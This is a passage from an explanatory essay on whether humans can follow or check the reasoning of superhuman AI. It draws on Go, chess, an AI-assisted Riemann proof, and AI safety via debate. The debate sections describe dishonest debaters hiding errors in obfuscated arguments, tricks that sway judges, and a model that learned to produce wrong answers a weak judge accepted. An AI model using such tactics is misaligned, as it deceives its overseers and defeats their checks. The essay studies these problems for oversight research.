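Nobody can give an example of a concept that humans could never form. The philosopher Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, calls a truth ineffable for us if we cannot, even in principle, represent it in thought or language. In a post for Oxford University Press (2017), he compared people with squirrels, which can represent some facts but not the fact that Greece has an economic crisis. Gods or aliens might say that humans are likewise too simple to represent some fact that only they could state.

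So the lack of an example is not evidence for or against closure, because people would be unable to give one whether or not ineffable truths exist.

Wolpert argues that things people cannot conceive of may still have effects they can observe, so a claim about such things need not be empty just because nobody can illustrate it. A better mind might predict some events that people attribute to chance or call too complicated to calculate.

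This suggests a partial test for Hibbard's machine. If its forecasts kept beating those of people who had the same records and plenty of computing power, and decades of work failed to explain its success, closure would be a serious possibility. But a pattern too long for people to use would produce much the same results, so the test could not show that the machine had a concept closed to people.

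In a second post for Oxford University Press, Hofweber suggests that ineffable facts might never matter to ordinary inquiry. He compares what people can represent with the whole numbers. Adding or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, never a fraction. Similarly, if people can represent an event or a fact, perhaps they can always represent what causes or explains it.

If that is true, closure is irrelevant to bank runs, because people can represent a bank run and so could represent whatever caused it. But while multiplying whole numbers always gives a whole number, dividing them can give a fraction, and nobody knows which operation looking for causes is more like. For squirrels it appears to be like division. A squirrel may notice that a bird feeder is empty but be unable to represent the cause, which is that the feeder's owner lost her job in an economic crisis. Hofweber's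 suggestion requires humans to differ from squirrels in this respect. They may well differ, since people have often invented new concepts to explain familiar events, but past success doesn't guarantee that they can represent every cause.

His suggestion also says nothing about length. An explanation might consist entirely of facts that people can represent and still take centuries to read.

### When more becomes different

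In his well-known 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson described how quantity can produce new kinds of thing. He agreed that large objects obey the same basic laws as their parts, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large objects behave.

One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. In a heavier molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen, the phosphorus flips about a tenth as often. If heavier fluorine atoms also replace the hydrogen, nobody can detect any flips. A sugar molecule stays left-handed or right-handed more or less permanently. As molecules get larger, they gain a lasting property, handedness, that chemists need a separate concept to describe.

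Anderson's examples make it plausible that a larger mind would have abilities that a smaller one lacks. They do less to support closure or unusable length, because chemists discovered handedness and can explain it in a sentence. If a machine studying a billion people found a new property of crowds, that property might also have a short description that people could learn.

A difference in amount can also decide an outcome without producing any new concept. Suppose a run empties a bank in six hours and analysts need 60 hours to trace how it is spreading. Working twice as fast, they would still be too late, but a machine eleven times as fast would finish with about half an hour to spare.

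The possible differences in speed are far greater than that. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a rough comparison. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could think faster than a person by a factor of

1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

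A machine with that advantage could do nearly 14 years of human thinking in a 12-hour night. This calculation describes what physics allows, not what any existing system does. If Anyone Builds It also cites the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered other societies even though their brains were no different in size or structure.

Several people who replied to DragonGod called the distinction between quantity and quality a distraction, because if an AI could destroy humanity, it would not matter which type of advantage it had. One of them added that the line is easy to draw only in hindsight. An observer of early humans might have seen animals slightly better at communicating and had no idea they would take over the world.

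The distinction matters for understanding, though not for danger, because each case calls for a different response. If the machine is only fast, people can slow it down or study its records later, although a minister who has to decide overnight would still have no time to follow the argument. If its reasoning is too long, a roughly correct summary may be enough. If people cannot grasp its concepts, neither more time nor a summary will help.

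### Concepts shaped by slow speech

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, puts numbers on his argument that people form general ideas because they think much faster than they can talk. He compares how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

A person can exchange about 60 bits a second by talking or reading, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Lawrence rounds this to 100. He estimates the brain's computing power from what it would take to simulate it, about a billion billion operations a second. Dividing the computing power by the communication rate gives a human factor of about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of 10.

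Both figures are rough. *The New World*, a set of lecture notes, puts a typical computer's processing at 6,400 billion bits a second, which would raise the computer's factor to 6,400. The human factor would still be more than a trillion times larger.

Lawrence shows how people cope with such a slow connection by describing a scene that the screenwriter Beau Willimon suggested. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and, without a word, goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows about her mother's death. The sound contains almost no information, but she understands what he means by it because they know each other well.

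A word like "panic" works in the same way, because listeners can fill in the rest from their own experience. Two machines would have less need for such shorthand. A person would take nine days to read out the rule with 760,099 numbers. One machine could send it to another in about a fortieth of a second, at 32 bits per number and a billion bits per second, so machines could use the rule as casually as people use the word "panic".

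Even with unlimited bandwidth, a machine would still need general ideas, because it would have to compress what it learned to predict cases it had not seen. But it would have no reason to make the result small enough for a conversation. Lawrence's argument is therefore good support for the claim that the machine's reasoning could be too long for people to use. It does not show that people could never form the machine's concepts if they had long enough to study them.

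One argument against a difference in kind is Lerchner's hypothesis that today's AI systems can only recombine human concepts, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the Abstraction Barrier. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot produce a new basic concept, because that takes a being with experiences who can connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, these systems could have no concepts that people cannot understand.

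Almost nobody brought up only on writing from before Newton would have discovered relativity, so the example of the AI trained on the same writing does not show a difference between machines and people. The discovery took many scientists, better instruments and more than two centuries of work after Newton. Programs that learned board games without human examples have also found ideas that expert players lacked, though a board game is far simpler than a society.

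Even if machines can form new concepts, those concepts have to be tested against the world, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and faster thinking cannot speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism. Some social processes are slow too. The Omniscience server could test an idea about rumours in an afternoon by sending different messages to different towns, but it would need decades to test an idea about how childhood friendships affect saving in middle age. It would therefore develop concepts of slow changes slowly, and people would have more time to learn them than they would during a bank run.

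### More than one scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that minds cannot be ranked as higher or lower. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he contends, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly sees human intelligence as one specialised type among many possible ones, and expects future AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

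He also thinks that every mind involves trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than people. This is a reasonable point about a brain or computer of fixed size. But engineers can keep adding computers, whereas a human brain has to fit inside a skull. A large enough machine could be better than a person at many things at once, even if it were not the best possible machine for any of them. And Hibbard's machine would only have to be better at reasoning about large numbers of people.

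Kelly's objection is stronger against Bostrom's comparison with animals. If there is no ladder of intelligence, the distance between people and chimpanzees is a poor guide to the distance between machines and people. But the objection doesn't make machines easier to understand, because Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, just as they invented aircraft with fixed wings and propellers instead of copying birds. He believes people will solve some of their hardest problems by working alongside such minds.

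Aircraft are an encouraging example because engineers understand how they fly. But Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and has a logic people cannot understand. Calling that mind different instead of superior would not help anyone follow its reasoning.

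## Whether people can follow machines that already outdo them

Machines already play board games far better than any person. In November 2026, an AI system also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. Games and proofs are not much like societies, but people have tried hard to learn from these machines, and their experience is the nearest thing to a test of Hibbard's claim.

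### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger. Elo ratings measure how strong players are, and the usual formula turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast:

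weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the best human would win less than one game in 1,600 against it.

When a program plays a game better than people do, they can't predict its moves well enough to match it. They can still check the moves to some extent, because anyone can play on from a position and see who wins.

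Indirect evidence suggests that people have also learned from these programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of the quality of individual decisions in Go games. That quality stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program using similar technology came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and by two points in less than two years before levelling off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

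Something else, such as better coaching, might have caused the rise. A second study therefore looked at Korean players in the army, who had no access to the free program. The army players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Players may have improved their moves by memorising the ones the program rates highest, without understanding them. Human moves have matched such a program's much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning* suggests that people copy its solutions and keep using them. A player who only copies will struggle as soon as an opponent does something unexpected. *Computers and chess masters* cites a third study, in which decisions improved as play became more novel, and interprets this as a sign that players were devising their own strategies. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a move copied from a program can also be new to human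 play.

Go players therefore learned something useful from machines within two years, but the machines still play far better than they do. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

### Teaching four chess champions

A more direct experiment used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

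AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers that the researchers studied. Before it moves, the program also explores how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a set of weights *v* such that, at every step,

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

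Here *z* is the list of numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, which makes most of the weights zero. If the numbers with nonzero weights were high whenever White's bishops had room to move, for example, *v* would stand for something like "free the bishops".

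Many of the concepts found this way were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know it yet, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared each remaining concept with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's own games. They dropped the 27.1% that did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

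Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
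| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Even after the lesson, they missed AlphaZero's move in more than half the puzzles.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because four people are a small sample and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The lesson may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The researchers did use such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much faster from examples of a concept than from random positions.

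One puzzle shows what a player can understand in such a move. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move, putting a bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the protection around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

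Anyone who has read this explanation can say how the result would change if the pawn were on a different square. They therefore pass Hills's test of understanding for this plan, even though the world's strongest players probably would not have found it.

In a second puzzle based on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, then advances a pawn that shelters its own king. Schut and colleagues can explain the plan in each puzzle, but say it is not immediately clear exactly what the two plans have in common from AlphaZero's point of view. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. People may therefore sometimes be able to use a machine's idea before anyone can say what it is.

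This partly answers the premise that the machine's reasoning has no version short enough for people. A person doesn't always need a short statement, because a few good examples may be enough. But the study shows only that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from examples, and their method could find only concepts with a fairly simple form inside AlphaZero's network. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar or useless, so their rejection isn't evidence that some ideas can't be learned.

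Other research suggests that chess networks share many but not all of their concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's internal numbers, even though it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, but this result does not show whether people could learn them.

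### New words for a machine's ideas

Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one, because existing words already have meanings. A new concept may need a new word. They avoided the problem by teaching with puzzles.

One of them, Been Kim, addressed the problem with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in a 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They proposed inventing words for concepts that people want to teach machines, and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to have a definite meaning. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one invented word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

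Length and variety are ideas people already had, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether people could learn a machine's new ideas. An AI watching a city might distinguish two kinds of crowd that economists treat as one, and call them "blick" and "dorn". These words would make the AI's explanations much shorter if a bank manager could learn the distinction from 50 examples, but she could not use the distinction if learning it took 50,000.

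### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread out. Nobody can tell where the next prime will be just by looking at the ones before it, but mathematicians have a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then once *x* is in the thousands, the estimate is never wrong by more than

√*x* × ln(*x*) ÷ 8π

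For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion.

Mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had proved hundreds of results that assume it. So they had predicted the conclusion correctly, although nobody had been able to prove it.

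On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A person who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish.

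Alpöge did not publish a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first said such a version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the real length at about 60,000. Reading 60,000 pages at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about five working years.

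It took only a day to check the proof by computer. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) say they have full confidence in it. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already examined this.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it on their own computers.
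- The code proves exactly that version of the hypothesis. Two independent programs compared them.
- Each step follows from earlier ones. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, agreed.

People could accept the result without reading the 17 million lines, but they had to understand the statement of the hypothesis and have good reason to trust the checkers.

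The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The association wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the Lean and Mathlib communities had finished their checks. Those checks leave little doubt that the proof is correct, but they don't address whether anyone understands it. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

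A human proof that appeared the same day had the opposite problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, and one expert had been doing so for months, but about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the argument.

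### Whether the idea has a short version

Alpöge has described the central idea of his proof in a few lines. It adapts a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov would build a polynomial that is zero at each of them several times over, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros when repeats count separately. If it is zero *m* times over at each solution, then

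number of solutions ≤ *d* ÷ *m*

and a large *m* gives a strong limit.

Anything like these repeated zeros is hard to find when working with whole numbers, so the proof instead uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length. For numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, or about a million for numbers up to a trillion.

A number theorist can learn from this description roughly why the method might work, but not why each part succeeds. In Bassler's terms, the proof may have some global surveyability, because experts can begin to grasp its plan, but it has almost no local surveyability, because nobody could check every step by hand. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics himself.

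Two weeks after the announcement, nobody knows how much shorter the proof can get. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Even a shorter proof would be difficult for anyone who hasn't studied that work.

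Other AI proofs have been easier to absorb. Several researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis within about a month. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about equations for fluid flow ranked first, a readable but incomplete proof about a related set of equations ranked second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked last.

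Mathematicians cannot always solve the problem by asking an AI for a readable account to go with the code. OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed, in a paper summarised by Torres, that the two proofs did not correspond. Someone who understood the written argument would therefore not have understood the one the computer had checked. Hibbard's machine could likewise give a minister a clear reason for closing a bank when its decision had rested on something else.

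In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and must give them insight. By this definition, the Lean code is not a proof. Paul Teller's reply to Tymoczko about the four-colour theorem also applies here, since an argument can establish a result even if nobody can follow it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than a correct answer.

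McBurnett quotes a 2026 lecture in which Tao called on mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". If mathematicians follow this advice, the Riemann proof will become a useful test of Hibbard's third premise. A readable version in a few years would show that a machine's first account of its reasoning can be far longer than necessary. If decades of work by people and AI systems failed to shorten the proof much, that would strengthen the case that some reasoning has no short version, but wouldn't prove it.

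### Exact rules and human affairs

In an online discussion, the AI researcher David Manheim contrasted fields where people could mostly follow the work of even an unlimited intelligence with fields where a superintelligence might act in ways they could never make sense of. His first example of a field people might be able to follow was chess. AlphaZero's games may look alien, but it is still playing chess, and people can see what it is doing.

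One reply to Manheim was that people don't understand all of chess either. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Some of these positions have a forced win that takes 50 moves, and the only known reason for many of the moves may be that every alternative is worse. As with the proof about Pythagorean triples, the answer depends on a very large number of cases.

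Manheim answered that these results come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence. A machine can list every chess position with a few pieces, but it could not list every possible drug or every way of influencing a crowd. To do well in those fields, it would need good judgement about where to look. He thought that if such judgement often produced moves like AlphaGo's 37th, machines might do things people could not understand.

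Another participant thought that most of a superintelligence's inventions would be surprising but teachable. Someone from the 16th century could learn how a nuclear bomb works from a good set of textbooks, but would learn very little from a day's visit to a nuclear plant. The comparison assumes that the machine would provide the textbooks and, as Manheim pointed out, that its inventions work on principles people can learn.

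Manheim gave city planning as a case where even a superhuman AI might have to stay understandable. A city is for its residents, so a design that confused them would be a bad one. Some attempts to steer a society have the same constraint. If Omniscience tries to persuade a depositor to leave her savings in the bank, its message has to make sense to her, and an investigator could read that message too. But the reason for sending it to her, and a different one to her neighbour, need not make sense to either of them. Manheim also worried about manipulation, because a much more intelligent system might be able to bring about almost any social outcome it aimed for.

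Reasoning about a society also lacks several features that helped people learn from games and proofs. A Go player can set up the same position a thousand times, try a different move each time and see how the program responds. Economists can't replay a bank run, and no two runs start from the same conditions. If an AI's new method stopped 60% of runs and the old one stopped 50%, economists would need to see roughly 390 runs under each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could test smaller ideas much faster, such as which wording calms people down, because Omniscience would have millions of conversations to learn from.

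Formal proofs also differ from social judgements because they must state a complete argument in defined terms. Claude could add a result to the Riemann proof only by expressing it in Lean, using definitions that build on a library written largely by people. A person could therefore, in principle, trace the definition of any concept in the proof back to familiar mathematics. This makes the proof poor evidence for concepts that humans can never form, but fairly good evidence that an argument made from definable concepts can be too long for people to use, at least at first. An AI that predicted bank runs would not have to write down a complete argument, and it could make excellent predictions even if it had no way to state its reasons.

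A society can also change before people understand an AI's account of it. If mathematicians take 20 years to understand the Riemann proof, it will still apply, because prime numbers don't change. If economists took 20 years to understand an AI's account of the depositors of 2026, many of those depositors would have died or moved their savings elsewhere. The economists would have learned mostly history, unless the account contained general ideas that also applied to other people.

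People are part of society, which gives them an advantage in understanding it that they lack with prime numbers. They know from experience what it is like to fear losing money or to trust a friend's advice. An AI explaining a bank run could rely on this knowledge, as a novelist does, and leave a lot unsaid.

People could learn this way only if they had access to the machine. Go players could practise against a strong program because one was free to download. The owner of Omniscience would make money from knowing what rivals did not, so would have little reason to let outsiders question the server. Those outsiders would be in much the same position as the Korean players in the army, who did not get significantly better while others learned from the new program.

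## Whether people can check conclusions they cannot follow

The chief executive in Hibbard's story could only trust the Omniscience server or switch it off. People accepted the Riemann proof after computers had checked it, so checking by computer may be another option. But an AI that advised a finance minister to close the banks on Thursday would rely on forecasts about people, which no proof checker can certify. The minister would need some other way to test an AI that reasons much better than she does.

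### Testing a stronger reasoner

People can sometimes check a conclusion they cannot follow by asking the right questions. Suppose a wine merchant says that two wines taste different, but his customer can't tell them apart. She tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass out of his sight and asks him which wine it is. She repeats this 20 times. If he is only guessing, he has about a one in a million chance of being right every time. If he is right every time, she has good reason to believe him, although she still can't taste the difference.

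Computer scientists call a test like this an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why the classic results about interactive proofs are hard to apply to AI. Those results assume that someone can write out the whole computation mathematically. But an AI's work may depend on human judgements that nobody can write out as a program, such as whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. The verifier can only ask a person, which is slow and expensive.

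In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second AI. The two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to remember the passport or hear everything about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

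The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where this holds.

### Twenty judgements for a million claims

Suppose an AI forecasts how much each of a million depositors will withdraw this week, then adds up the forecasts to get £400 million. A second AI flags the total as wrong. A judge who spent a minute on each forecast would need nearly two years of nonstop work to check them all.

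In a debate, the judge asks the first AI for the totals of the two halves of the list. She checks that they add up to £400 million and asks the second AI which half is wrong. The first AI then splits that half in two, and they continue until one depositor is left. The judge looks at that depositor's forecast and decides who is right. In general,

number of splits = log₂(number of claims)

A million claims therefore need about 20 judgements, nearly all of them simple additions, and a billion claims need about 30.

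Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the primes below a very large number. They also show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves. However, debating perfectly could require far more computing power than any real AI has.

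In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, chose the pixels.

The judge of the bank forecast would check the conclusion without following the reasoning. She would learn whether to believe the total, but not why so many people were about to withdraw or how the total would change if the shopkeeper kept taking the bank's cheques.

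### An error that nobody can find

The splitting method works only if the second AI can tell which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below a certain point and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may have to find a factor to say which, and that could take far more computing power than it has. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing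 where the factors are.

Now suppose that the argument about the bank needs all of its million claims to be true, that one is false, and that neither AI knows which. If the second AI guesses at each of the 20 splits, it will reach the false claim about once in a million debates. If the judge inspects 1,000 claims at random instead, she will find it about once in a thousand tries. She would have to inspect half a million to have an even chance of finding it. Random inspection works much better when there are many errors. If 1% of the claims were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false claim 95% of the time.

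The judge can't just reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is sound or flawed, nearly every step the judge inspects is correct. She often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side in these debates, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to expect.

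They traced the problem to the way experts know things. An experienced banker might be right to feel 90% sure that a bank run is coming, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The same can happen with an AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation short enough for an AI to judge may become impossibly long when written in a form that people can judge. If Hibbard's machine used concepts that people lacked, it would have to translate its reasoning into an enormous number of ordinary claims. A second machine that understood the original reasoning perfectly might still be unable to find a mistake in the translation.

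### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an AI gains little from an error that neither side can find. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a human judges the last one. The prover earns points according to how wrong the estimates were.

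Suppose the prover divides its million claims into ten parts, and both AIs know that one part contains an error but not which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still be sure that the whole argument fails. If the prover picks a part that is true, the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by at most one point, so the prover gains very little.

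The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest argument, so the honest prover needs one that doesn't depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part changes

If a conclusion needs all of a million claims to be true, ρ is a million, because a single error anywhere overturns it. If a conclusion about whether a drug works follows the majority of studies, and two-thirds of them are favourable, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

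The method also assumes that the prover can answer every question its argument raises, and it guarantees honesty only on average. A prover defending a true conclusion will lose if no stable argument for it exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't tell an unstable argument for a true conclusion from a false argument. Three of them found and fixed a mistake in an earlier version of their main theorem.

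In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler method that works on each question, not just on average. The second AI can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or choose a part to examine. Suppose the first AI says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be false examples, so checking one at random will expose a false example at least a quarter of the time. If the first AI had said 50 of 99, a single false example could reverse the majority, and the second AI might have to check all 50 to find it.

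Now suppose that each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, with a two-thirds majority at every level. The argument contains about a million elementary claims, but a single debate still has at least a 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4) chance of exposing a false conclusion. A judge who heard 300 debates would catch it about 99% of the time. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only as a source of answers.

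Chen and colleagues showed that a single AI can be enough to check a conclusion if the conclusion would still hold even if a small share of the answers were wrong. This removes the need for two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful.

These methods would work better for some forecasts about society than for others. A forecast that thousands of nervous depositors will withdraw can be right despite many mistakes about individuals. A forecast that one phone call will start a run is much easier to get wrong, because the rumour might have to pass through 20 particular people, and a mistake about any of them could make the forecast wrong. Hibbard's machine would have its greatest advantage over ordinary statistics in cases like the phone call, but its conclusions there would also be the hardest to check.

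### Debates with real judges

Even a good method of checking an AI's conclusions fails if the human judge gets the final question wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, then some of them read a debate between two copies of an AI model. The debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, did not improve. Guessing would have scored 50%, so people who read the debates did only a little better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges scored 65.3%.

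A minister advised by one machine would be in the weaker position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

Judges can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But an AI trained to win debates would have an incentive to find tricks that work.

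AI judges are cheaper than people, but results with them are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions, its best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and its accuracy stayed high for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. In early trials, however, the critic learned to sway the judge with long objections, so the researchers had to limit their length.

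In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them.

All these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges, but most questions about social policy have no known answers.

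### Judging a policy

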